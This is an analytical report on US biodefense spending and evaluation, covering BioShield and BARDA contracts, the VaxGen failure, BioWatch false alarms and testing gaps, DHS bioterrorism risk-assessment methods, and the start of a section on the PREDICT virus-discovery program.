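expected profit = p × V − C

The first BioShield contract was worth $877.5 million. According to GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that developing a vaccine costs between $500 million and $1.2 billion. Even at the low end of that range, a company would need a 57 percent chance of success to break even. With a 30 percent chance, it would expect to lose about $237 million.

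In December 2006 Congress let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value for milestones reached before delivery. In the same example, a company that collected every milestone payment and then failed would keep $439 million. Milestone payments would turn the company's expected loss into an expected gain of about $70 million, and taxpayers would bear much of the cost of failure.

The same law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the late and expensive stages of development, such as large trials and the move from laboratory batches to factory production. By 2013 Congress had cancelled or redirected $2.291 billion of the original BioShield fund, and $1.825 billion of that went to BARDA for advanced development.

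HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion to 12 countermeasures. It spent $700 million on 29 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine, or about $24 a dose, and $530 million on 125,000 doses of raxibacumab, an antibody treatment for anthrax, or about $4,200 a dose. The total number of doses is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the money bought.

### How a threat becomes a purchase

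The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that contains BARDA, leads the process. It works with other agencies through a group called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise.

| Step | Who decides | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a material threat | Department of Homeland Security | Could this agent harm enough people to affect national security? |
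| Set a requirement | ASPR, after consulting the other agencies | Which products does the country need, and how many doses? |
| Fund development | National Institutes of Health (NIH) for early research, then BARDA | Is the candidate promising enough to continue? |
| Sign a BioShield contract | HHS | Do the data suggest that the product will qualify for approval within ten years? |
| Pay for milestones and deliveries | ASPR | Has the company met the terms? |
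| Approve the product or authorize emergency use | FDA for approval, HHS for emergency use | Do the likely benefits outweigh the risks? |
| Store and replace doses | Strategic National Stockpile, now part of ASPR | Which expiring products should the budget replace? |

In the program's early years, the Secretary of Homeland Security also had to agree to a contract and the president had to approve it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Apart from those sign-offs and the threat declaration, HHS makes every decision in the table. FDA has its own scientific standards, but no outside body has to agree that a product was worth buying.

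The threat declaration is a yes-or-no decision that draws on intelligence and on separate assessments of how an attack might unfold. GAO noted that it did not compare one agent's risk with another's or set the order of purchases, which ASPR decided. Homeland Security had issued assessments for 13 agents by 2007, and the list had grown to 17 threats by 2026.

### From animals to people

FDA normally approves a drug only after trials show that it helps patients. A regulation it adopted in 2002, known as the Animal Rule, allows animal studies to take the place of those trials when exposing people would be unethical and studying natural cases is not feasible. Companies must still test safety in human volunteers. FDA also requires four things:

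1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in a single species that scientists know to be a good model.
3. The studies measure something that matters to patients, usually survival.
4. Data from animals and people allow the company to choose a dose likely to work in humans.

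The inference from animals to people depends mostly on the last condition. Suppose infected monkeys survive best when the level of a drug in their blood reaches 100 units. Researchers give the drug to healthy people and find that 10 milligrams per kilogram produces a level of 50 units, while 20 milligrams produces 100. They choose 20 milligrams or a little more. The volunteers' blood tests show that the dose reaches the target, but the target comes from monkeys. If infected people needed 200 units, the chosen dose would produce only about half the level they needed, and no test on healthy volunteers would reveal this. Vaccine developers make a similar inference using antibody levels.

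FDA approved raxibacumab this way in 2012. In the main treatment studies, 8 of 18 rabbits and 9 of 14 monkeys survived anthrax at the chosen dose, while all the animals given a placebo died. These results are strong evidence that the drug works in those animals, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With only 14 monkeys, the 95 percent confidence interval for their survival runs from about 35 to 87 percent. That interval doesn't account for any difference between monkeys and people, which a larger monkey study could not measure.

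In 2011 HHS agreed to buy 1.7 million courses of tecovirimat, a smallpox antiviral, for $433 million. FDA approved the drug in 2018, largely because it kept monkeys and rabbits alive after infection with viruses related to smallpox. Doctors then used it against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, which provided a partial test in humans. In 2024 two randomized trials found that it did not help mpox patients' sores heal faster than a placebo. The drug might still save lives in a smallpox outbreak, because the animal studies measured survival, and the mpox trials could show little about survival when very few patients died. But the trials justify less confidence in the drug than the animal results alone would.

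### What an approval or a stockpiled dose shows

FDA approval means the agency judged that a product's likely benefits outweigh its risks, sometimes without any evidence from infected people. A dose in a warehouse shows that the government has the product, but each later step in the theory of change can reduce how many lives the product saves.

Suppose the stockpile holds enough of a drug for 80 percent of the people who need it, half of that supply could reach people in time, and 80 percent of the people it reached would take it. Suppose also that the drug would save 64 percent of those who took it and would otherwise have died. The program would then prevent about 20 percent of the deaths (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.64). Stockpile records show only how many people the supply could cover, and animal studies help estimate only how many of those who take the drug it would save.

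ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) reports that the stockpile's records are 99.98 percent accurate across an inventory worth $11.9 billion. Staff also check the buildings where states would receive supplies, including 13 sites in 2025. Those checks are a more direct test of whether supplies would reach people, but they do not measure how quickly a city could hand out pills to frightened residents.

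ASPR sets itself yearly targets, and these were among its results for fiscal year 2025:

| Measure | Target | Result | ASPR's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countermeasures licensed | 4 | 10 | Intermediate outcome |
| New countermeasures eligible for emergency-use review | 1 | 0 | Intermediate outcome |
| Manufacturers given technical help | 75 | 80 | Intermediate outcome |
| Countermeasures supported by BioShield, total to date | 43 | 39 | Outcome |
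| Countermeasures delivered, total to date | 34 | 34 | Intermediate outcome |

All five measures are outputs, however they are labeled. The count of licensed products is the most informative, because FDA has checked each one. The delivery count is less reliable, since the same document gives the total as 27 in one place and 34 in another. Running totals also make progress look better than it is, because they can rise even in a poor year. ASPR plans to switch its BioShield measures to single-year counts in 2027.

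Natural outbreaks can provide better evidence, though they may end too soon. Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak in November 2025 and asked for an experimental vaccine that BARDA had helped develop. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), the first supplies arrived within about two weeks, and a trial began on December 8. It enrolled 527 people, 310 of them in a randomized comparison. Because the cases then stopped, the trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented the disease, but it did produce data on safety and immune response.

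### The VaxGen contract

HHS signed the first BioShield contract on November 4, 2004, with VaxGen, a small biotechnology company in California. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months. The new one used a single purified anthrax protein made by genetic engineering, and the government hoped it would require no more than three doses.

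An NIH institute had been paying VaxGen and a British company, Avecia, to develop competing versions of the vaccine, so that one could fail without ending the effort. VaxGen's version was far from ready. The company was at least a year from finishing the second of three phases of human trials, and it was still working on tests of whether the vaccine would stay potent in storage, a basic requirement for a stockpile.

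GAO asked the people involved how likely success had seemed. An HHS official had put the chance at 80 to 90 percent, while VaxGen had put it at 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts said that a vaccine at that stage usually had a 30 percent chance and needed another five to eight years. A single failure cannot show which estimate was right, but the HHS figure was a subjective impression, and officials had not used a standard scale to judge the vaccine's maturity. VaxGen accepted the terms because it expected HHS to be flexible about the deadline.

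The contract also made it harder to finish the vaccine. After HHS signed it, the NIH institute cancelled some later development milestones to free up money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet. VaxGen asked for an advance payment, which the law allowed, but HHS refused. The company never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left at a critical point. An expert panel examined the storage problem. NIH officials said VaxGen declined their offer to pay for specialists, while VaxGen said NIH declined to pay for the work the panel recommended.

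Nobody had settled what data the vaccine needed, either. The contract required enough for "contingency use", a phrase FDA did not use. Seven months after the signing, FDA published draft guidance on emergency use. NIH officials had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30 percent of the way to a license, but they read the guidance as requiring 85 to 90 percent. A meeting in December 2005, more than a year into the contract, revealed that FDA and the other parties disagreed about the purpose of the next trial. HHS had meanwhile bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap, and FDA said the new vaccine would be used only after those ran out.

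In May 2006 HHS gave VaxGen two more years. On November 3, FDA blocked the next trial because the company had not shown that the vaccine was stable enough. VaxGen missed its deadline for starting the trial, and HHS ended the contract in December.

Payment on delivery protected the purchase money, since HHS could cancel without buying any doses. But a careful review in 2004 could have found most of what the missed milestone revealed. NIH had already extended VaxGen's first development contract because of the storage tests, and NIH officials told GAO that it had been too early for a BioShield purchase. HHS had the relevant expertise but signed the contract anyway, citing the urgency of the threat.

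In October 2007, GAO recommended that HHS define how it would use a product, and what requirements the product must meet, before signing a contract. GAO also recommended that HHS destroy expired BioThrax, some of which ASPR was keeping for emergencies in breach of FDA rules. Its third recommendation was that HHS share a single anthrax vaccine inventory with the Department of Defense, which vaccinates troops and could use older doses before they expired. Without a shared inventory, GAO expected more than $100 million worth of vaccine to be wasted each year. Both departments broadly agreed but said that sharing an inventory might require new laws. GAO also warned that HHS might repeat its mistakes because it had not formally studied why the contract failed.

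### Factories that were not ready

In 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, spread through the United States before manufacturers could supply enough vaccine. HHS responded in 2012 by creating three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing (CIADM). The centers were meant to help other companies make countermeasures in normal times and to produce at least 50 million finished vaccine doses within four months in an influenza pandemic.

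GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) followed the money, which is rounded here:

| Site | Federal spending on construction and training | Production orders before COVID-19 | Orders during COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $137 million | $32 million | $506 million |
| Texas A&M University | $177 million | $1 million | $272 million |
| CSL Seqirus, North Carolina | $90 million | None | None (left the program in 2018) |

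The program had passed most of the usual checks. The sites had modern equipment and training programs, and they had invested about $205 million of their own money. But a factory also needs staff who regularly make products at full scale, and the sites had almost nothing to make. In 2018, a team from BARDA and the Department of Defense found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent.

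BARDA officials and one of the sites estimated that keeping a facility ready would cost $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA had been spending about $4 million a year on orders across the whole program. It sought more money, but HHS left the request out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020. Private companies stayed away partly because they feared the government would take over the production lines in an emergency. BARDA avoided officially declaring sites ready because it would then have had to pay fees it could not afford. It also found the sites hard to assess when they had no product to inspect.

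When COVID-19 arrived, BARDA reserved capacity at the two remaining sites for about $779 million, which would have kept both ready for an estimated 6 to 13 years. The sites had to hire staff and build quality controls while starting production. Emergent stopped work from April to July 2021 after reporting cross-contamination, and an FDA inspection found practices that could have let one vaccine contaminate another. BARDA and Emergent ended their contract that November. BARDA's auditors also found poor record keeping at Texas A&M's main subcontractor. The sites made some vaccine ingredients, but their officials could not say whether any had reached the public. None of the centers could reliably supply the country.

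In this case, an internal review had found the weakness two years before the emergency. The department knew the factories were idle but did not fund a solution.

HHS replaced the centers with a consortium of companies called BioMaP, on the theory that larger manufacturers will keep their skills through ordinary commercial work. In February 2023 GAO recommended that BARDA systematically assess the new program's risks, including its funding and its shortage of contracting staff, and HHS agreed. According to the online record for GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), HHS described a plan for evaluating BioMaP in August 2023. In September 2025 it supplied a document on how BARDA tracks and reports risks, and in May 2026 it supplied evidence of a tool that BioMaP's managers use to do this. GAO then marked the recommendation as implemented.

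GAO had asked for a process, and HHS created one. That is an improvement on 2007, when HHS had not studied its own failure. But the idle factories had also undergone audits and site visits, so paperwork about risk is weak evidence that BioMaP could make vaccines quickly. A large trial run would be better evidence. The evidence for ASPR's influenza program is similarly limited. The program reported in 2025 that manufacturers could produce 660 million doses of vaccine antigen, the active ingredient, within six months. This exactly matched its target, but no pandemic has tested that capacity.

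### The case for the program

BARDA's defenders first cite the number of approvals, licenses and clearances the FDA has granted to products it supported, which reached 110 by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. The total combines very different achievements. ASPR's list of five BioShield products newly licensed since 2024 includes two antibiotics, but also a burn treatment extended to children, a wound dressing approved for radiation injuries and a freeze-dried form of an existing smallpox vaccine. Other approvals are for diagnostic tests. Still, BARDA has a stronger case for counterfactual impact than most funders of prevention, because many of these products address threats for which the government is the only large buyer, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for them.

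Some of the products have also been useful without an attack. ASPR counts two vaccines and six treatments funded through BioShield that doctors have used in recent emergencies. In 2024 a Louisiana welder with a rare form of anthrax recovered after treatment that included an antibody from the stockpile. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, the United States sent diagnostic tests and an antibody treatment that BARDA had helped develop. Forty-five of the 64 patients died. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many deaths the American supplies prevented.

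COVID-19 is the largest example. Before 2020, BARDA had helped pay for Moderna's Zika vaccine, Janssen's Ebola vaccine and Regeneron's Ebola antibodies. Each company adapted the technology behind its earlier product for COVID-19, and Moderna's vaccine was one of the two that reached Americans in December 2020. BARDA also already had contract managers who could handle large vaccine orders within months.

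BARDA's share of the credit is harder to judge. NIH scientists, the Pentagon's research agency and private investors had also supported Moderna's technology. Pfizer and BioNTech developed a similar vaccine without BARDA's development money, though they had a large advance order from the US government. That order worked much like a BioShield contract, and it succeeded because the vaccine was much closer to completion than VaxGen's and the manufacturer was far larger.

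### Who sets the priorities

Outside reviewers have found it hard to see how HHS chooses which countermeasures to buy. GAO concluded that the original requirement for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine was not based on objective data. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service observed that the government still had no countermeasures against many of the agents it considered most dangerous. About three-quarters of the first decade's spending had gone to countermeasures against anthrax and smallpox. That might have been the right choice, since both could kill very large numbers of people, but the list of material threats did not rank them above Ebola or plague.

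ASPR's budget plan of July 2026 ranks priorities more clearly, with emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections at the top. The agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion for 2025 through 2029, about twice what they would receive if funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026. BARDA's share would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The agencies based these estimates on their own professional judgment and did not weigh other uses of the money, so the estimates are closer to a wish list than a comparison of costs and benefits.

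The plan also lowers earlier cost estimates for four anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products, because the old figures did not match past budgets or manufacturing capacity. The lower estimates make the plan more realistic, but they do not indicate whether the threat has shrunk. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in countermeasure supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that the document lacks a cohesive action plan.

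### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. The vaccine used mRNA, which causes the body to make a fragment of a virus so the immune system learns to recognize it. On August 5, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its other work on mRNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from other contracts and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. A few projects near completion could continue.

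Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, and the department named whole-virus vaccines as one option. The announcement gave no results for individual projects. *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects* (Edwards, 2025) reported that many health officials expected the decision to slow the response to the next pandemic.

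Kennedy's claim is partly right about infection but wrong as a general judgment. Protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, especially as new variants spread, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. In June 2025 Moderna reported that in a trial of some 40,000 older adults, its mRNA flu vaccine led to about 27 percent fewer cases of flu than a standard shot. More importantly, HHS judged the projects by how well mRNA vaccines prevent familiar infections, while their main value to BARDA is speed. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine entered human trials about two months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In a pandemic, a vaccine that reduces deaths could be worth more than a better one that arrives a year later. The cuts also fit poorly with the government's own ranking of respiratory diseases as a top priority.

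In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut BARDA's development budget for 2027 by 31 percent, to $654 million, and BioShield by 15 percent, to $725 million. ASPR said the remaining money would go to the highest-priority products for all 17 material threats, but it did not estimate how much protection the country would lose. Congress had rejected a similar request a year earlier, giving ASPR as a whole $3.7 billion for 2026 when the president had asked for $2.8 billion.

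BARDA has expanded a competition for antiviral drugs that each work against several related viruses. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) names nine winning teams, which will each receive $2.5 million for early research, out of a total of $150 million. Later prizes depend on reaching milestones, so BARDA can avoid VaxGen's main problem by dropping a weak candidate before promising to buy millions of doses. The milestones will show which compounds stop viruses in the laboratory, several steps before anyone can tell whether they would help patients in an epidemic.

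## BioWatch and the US bioterrorism risk assessments

Many of the drugs in the national stockpile work best if people take them before they feel ill, so health officials need to learn of a biological attack quickly. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to provide that warning in American cities. Officials also had to decide which of many possible attacks to prepare for. Because there were almost no past attacks to study, DHS asked experts to estimate the probabilities, and in 2006 it combined their answers into its first bioterrorism risk assessment. BioWatch officials used the assessments to decide which agents to focus on, and the White House wanted them to guide other biodefense spending, including spending on countermeasures.

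### How BioWatch works

DHS had BioWatch samplers in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement, using equipment that other air-monitoring programs already had. By the time of GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), the network had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas and cost nearly $87 million a year.

Each BioWatch sampler draws air through a filter. Workers take the filters to public health laboratories, where technicians test them for the DNA of a few dangerous agents. The technicians use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. If the first test for an agent is positive, they run several more that look for other parts of its DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares an alarm, and a local committee of health officials and emergency workers decides what to do. The process takes between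 12 and 36 hours.

An alarm saves lives only if officials believe it and hand out medicine in time. GAO pointed out that DHS controls little of that response, so even a perfect detector would have an uncertain effect on the death toll.

### 149 alarms and no attacks

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 alarms, none of which came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from a harmless relative of one of the dangerous bacteria that BioWatch tests for. The relative lives naturally in the environment, but scientists had never had a reason to check how common it was.

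The alarms are some evidence that the samplers can collect bacterial DNA from city air and that the laboratories can detect it. But they only measure how often BioWatch reacts when there is no attack. The record would look the same whether BioWatch's chance of detecting a real attack were 10 percent or 90 percent.

The false alarms also make a true alarm harder to believe. BioWatch averaged about 12 false alarms a year. If a real attack happened once every 50 years and BioWatch never missed one, officials would see about 600 false alarms for each true one, so an official who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right.

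In 2011 and 2012, DHS adopted a stricter threshold for a positive result and new tests that could tell the dangerous bacterium from its harmless relatives. After the last of these changes, BioWatch had no more alarms through 2014. This may be an improvement, but a stricter threshold generally makes a test less sensitive as well as less prone to false alarms. Program staff could see within a year or two that the alarms had stopped, but they might not discover a loss of sensitivity until BioWatch missed an attack. GAO also noted that the number of alarms had varied widely before the changes, for unexplained reasons.

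The National Academies concluded in 2015 that false alarms cannot be permanently fixed, because bacteria keep evolving and new relatives of the targeted pathogens keep appearing. They recommended that DHS keep checking its tests against an updated collection of these bacteria.

### Testing a detector without an attack

Nobody can release a dangerous agent in a city to see whether the samplers catch it. DHS relied mainly on four sets of tests:

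| Testers | What they measured | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | The lowest concentration the whole system could reliably detect | Used killed agents in a chamber, without the dust and pollution of city air |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | How much material technicians recover from the filter and how much DNA they extract | Covered only some steps, which may work differently in combination |
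| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | How well the sampler traps particles | Used harmless substitutes in a chamber |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Whether PCR finds the right DNA and ignores other DNA | Involved no air sampling |

A Navy laboratory also released a harmless substitute outdoors, and the BioWatch equipment detected it. But the testers did not vary the concentration systematically, so they could not estimate the lowest concentration the system would detect.

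DHS said BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack, which it defined as one that would sicken at least 10,000 people. To support that claim, analysts would have to combine the samplers' measured sensitivity and actual locations with a model of how an agent spreads through a city. They could then simulate many attacks of that size and count how many the samplers detected.

GAO looked for such a calculation and found none. Sandia National Laboratories had modeled hypothetical networks with samplers in ideal places. Other modelers had helped choose the real sites, but they used a 2004 test of an earlier version of the system and considered only one agent. None of the modelers had fully accounted for the uncertainty in their results. For example, they used a single estimate of how infectious each agent is to people, although some estimates came from experiments on monkeys.

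DHS's preferred measure, "fraction of population protected", caused another problem because it gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. Suppose a simulation includes ten catastrophic attacks, one of which infects 500,000 people while the others infect 20,000 each. If the samplers detect only the largest attack, they catch 10 percent of the attacks, but the system scores about 74 percent on DHS's measure because that attack accounts for that share of the people infected. Weighting by infections is reasonable for a health program, but DHS cannot use the score to confirm that BioWatch reliably detects attacks that make 10,000 people ill.

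### GAO's advice and the department's reply

After 12 years, DHS still had no performance requirements for BioWatch. For example, it had never specified how sensitive a sampler must be for the network to detect 80 percent of catastrophic attacks. Testers could therefore report results but had no standard for deciding whether the system passed.

GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it had set requirements, measured the existing system against them and given a full account of the uncertainties. The value of an upgrade depends on how much it would raise the detection rate, and DHS did not know the existing system's rate. For example, an increase from 30 to 60 percent might justify a large expense, but one from 88 to 90 percent probably would not.

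DHS accepted the recommendations but disputed the findings behind them. It said its tests had already established what BioWatch could do and would serve as a baseline for future improvements. It also said it understood the uncertainties well enough, but agreed to collect them in one document by April 2016. GAO replied that a baseline based on existing test results does not show whether the system can meet its goal. When the auditors asked how the population measure translated into attacks of a particular size, officials declined to explain.

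GAO had the better argument. DHS could have set a requirement and combined the results it already had without testing live agents in a city, which it was right to say it could not do. In 2011, the National Academies had also questioned BioWatch's ability to detect attacks, finding that DHS had deployed the technology without enough testing. They recommended better links between BioWatch and the wider system for tracking disease. Tom Ridge, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that the department had made "only limited progress with BioWatch".

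### Three failed upgrades

From 2003 DHS tried to develop an automatic sampler that would test the air every four to six hours and send the results over a network. In trials, some of the machines needed unscheduled maintenance because of traffic fumes and metal dust from train brakes. DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014 because it concluded that the advantages did not justify the cost.

DHS later abandoned two more attempts to upgrade or replace BioWatch, according to the online record for GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015). It ended an enhancement program in 2018 because the program was neither technically feasible nor affordable. In March 2024 it gave up on BD21, a planned replacement, after tests and other assessments showed that the main technologies were not mature enough. GAO credited DHS with testing these projects earlier and more realistically. But GAO closed its main recommendation,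 that DHS establish what BioWatch itself could do, as not implemented.

DHS was therefore more careful with the replacements than it had been with BioWatch. It stopped them when the evidence was poor, but kept BioWatch running without comparable evidence in its favor.

In November 2026 BioWatch was still monitoring more than 30 cities. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, suggests that nobody wanted to close a program that might detect an attack, because they could be blamed if one was then missed. He also blames Congress for not paying for improvements and DHS for not making the case for them. The upgrades were cancelled partly for lack of funding, the reason given in a New York Times article that Mauroni criticizes, but the GAO record shows that the technology was also not ready.

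DHS now plans to spend more on biosurveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that the department is testing about 16 detection technologies side by side in boxes in the New York subway and may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. In November it chose eight finalists in a contest worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that find known and unknown threats in genetic data from the environment. According to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026), DHS considers traditional detection methods insufficient against computer-designed threats. The subway trials should at least show how real dirt affects the detectors and how often they give false alarms. But DHS will still need to set the kind of requirement it never set for BioWatch before it can decide whether any of them is good enough.

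### Multiplying probabilities along a tree

In April 2004 the White House ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to produce the first one, which ranked 28 agents by risk.

The analysts used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack, from the decision to attack through to the medical response. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each branch, given what had happened earlier in the tree. Computer models then estimated the harm at the end. The risk from one path through the tree is:

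risk = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × C

Each p is the probability of one step, and C is the harm if all of them happen. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 2 percent, the chance that the attackers choose a given agent is 10 percent, the chance of success is 20 percent, and the expected harm is 5,000 deaths, the path adds 2 deaths a year to that agent's score. The agent's total over all paths determines its rank.

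DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the council's report, made 13 recommendations and advised against using DHS's assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it.

Several criticisms were about needless complexity. Experts had to provide a range of possible probabilities for each step and weight each probability. Yet an expert who thought a probability was equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent would have had the same effect on the result as one who said 20 percent. The disease models required data that nobody had. The analysts also calculated the risk of repeated attacks as if nothing would change after the first one.

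The committee also objected that DHS reported each agent's risk only relative to the others. Readers could learn that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether that meant two deaths a year or 2,000, so they could not use the results to decide how much to spend on defending against bioterrorism overall.

### An attacker who reacts

The committee's most important criticism was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Engineers developed event trees for machine failures and natural hazards, which can reasonably be treated as random because they do not react to precautions. A terrorist group, however, may choose another weapon because the government has stockpiled a vaccine. The National Research Council wrote that the odds of an attacker picking a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

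In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) illustrated the problem with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argued that experts would previously have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airplanes as weapons, and that multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism is not quite right, because any single detailed scenario is unlikely and the total risk comes from adding up a great many of them. The more serious error is to keep the probabilities fixed when the attacker can see the defenses and respond to them.

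In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report, the committee described an alternative with three stages. The government chooses its defenses, which are too large to hide. The attacker observes them and chooses the attack that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The best defense is the one that leaves the attacker with the least damaging best option:

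best defense = the choice of d that minimizes [the maximum over a of D(d, a)]

Here d is a set of defenses, a is an attack, and D is the damage that remains after the response.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a terrorist group will make one attack and can choose among three threats. The government can afford either a vaccine that would cut deaths from threat A by 60 percent, or better hospitals that would cut deaths from all three by 30 percent. The first two rows give the inputs, and the others give expected deaths:

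| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' probability that the group chooses it | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Deaths if the group chooses it | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | |
| No new defense, experts' probabilities | 7,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 9,200 |
| Vaccine, same probabilities | 2,800 | 1,800 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Vaccine, attacker reacts | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Hospitals, same probabilities | 4,900 | 1,260 | 280 | 6,440 |
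| Hospitals, attacker reacts | 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 7,000 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine is the better purchase, and threat A still ranks first after the government buys the vaccine. If the attacker reacts by switching to threat B, that threat moves to the top. The vaccine then saves far fewer lives than the analysts expected, and the hospitals become the better purchase.

### The department's defense

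In a rebuttal to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already taken terrorists' goals into account. The experts came from the intelligence agencies and had some information about what terrorist groups did. DHS also said that one committee member had defended this approach at a meeting in February 2007.

DHS also argued that the attackers in the committee's models were too clever. It said that even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict which attack would do the most harm. A realistic model would have to include what the terrorists believed would happen, and there was little data on that.

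DHS had two specialists poll other risk analysts, including Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and Ralph Keeney of Duke University, and reported that many questions the committee treated as settled were still open to debate. DHS added that a simpler analysis in the 2006 assessment had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities. That is some reassurance about the calculations, but two methods can agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions about terrorists.

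An expert can allow for an intelligent attacker when estimating what a group would do today. But to choose between purchases, a funder also needs to know what the group would do after the government buys a vaccine, and a single estimate based on today's defenses doesn't include that. The committee's model predicts the response by assuming the attacker will do the most damage possible, which can also mislead funders if attackers are poorly informed.

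The example can show how much depends on this disagreement. Let q be the probability that the group reacts perfectly to the new defense, and assume that it otherwise behaves as the experts predicted:

1. With the vaccine, expected deaths are 5,000 + 4,000q.
2. With better hospitals, they are 6,440 + 560q.
3. The two are equal when q is about 0.42, so the hospitals are better if the group is more likely than that to react.
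4. After the government buys the vaccine, threat B overtakes threat A in the ranking as soon as q exceeds 0.1.

A funder can doubt the original ranking without assuming an all-knowing attacker. But someone still has to estimate q, and there have been too few attacks to check that estimate.

The committee did not claim to have a complete solution. It also suggested a decision tree from the terrorist's point of view, a model based on game theory, and exercises in which people play the attackers. These exercises are an inexpensive way to find weaknesses planners have overlooked, but they do not directly show how to divide a budget among defenses.

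### What changed afterwards

DHS said it had found only one real mathematical mistake in the 2006 assessment, which had not affected the results and had been corrected for the 2008 edition. It had also adopted several suggestions from the committee's interim report and planned to study decision models in fiscal year 2009. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to incorporate the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated. Parnell and colleagues responded that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would alter the committee's judgment of the method.

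DHS issued another full assessment in 2010, but it still did not address all of the recommendations. According to GAO, DHS had not issued another by October 2015, although the White House had ordered one every two years. BioWatch officials had told the auditors in 2012 that they used the assessment because it was the most relevant one available.

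## PREDICT: a virus discovery program judged by what it collected

BioWatch laboratories test for a few known dangerous agents. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed most American foreign aid, ran a program called PREDICT from 2009 to 2020 to look for viruses that nobody had identified yet. Its teams caught bats, rodents and other wild animals and searched samples from them for viruses that might one day infect people. The program cost roughly $200 million, according to *The Global Virome in One Network (VIRION)*, a paper on a database of animal viruses.

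The University of California, Davis, led the work with EcoHealth Alliance, Metabiota, the Smithsonian Institution and the Wildlife Conservation Society. USAID's *Reducing Pandemic Risk, Promoting Global Health* reports that they started in 20 countries and later worked in 31. USAID concentrated on "hot spots" where new diseases had emerged before. *U.S. Government engagement in support of global disease surveillance* lists the Congo Basin, Southeast Asia, the Amazon and the Ganges plain as hot spots.

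The theory of change went roughly like this:

1. Field teams sample animals in the hot spots.
2. Laboratories find new viruses in the samples.
3. Scientists work out which of these viruses could infect people and spread.
4. Communities avoid the animals that carry them, and researchers start on tests, drugs and vaccines.
5. Fewer viruses reach people, and doctors contain the ones that do.

PREDICT could count the animals it sampled and the viruses it found. Critics mostly doubted that anyone could tell which of the viruses were dangerous.

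### What PREDICT reported

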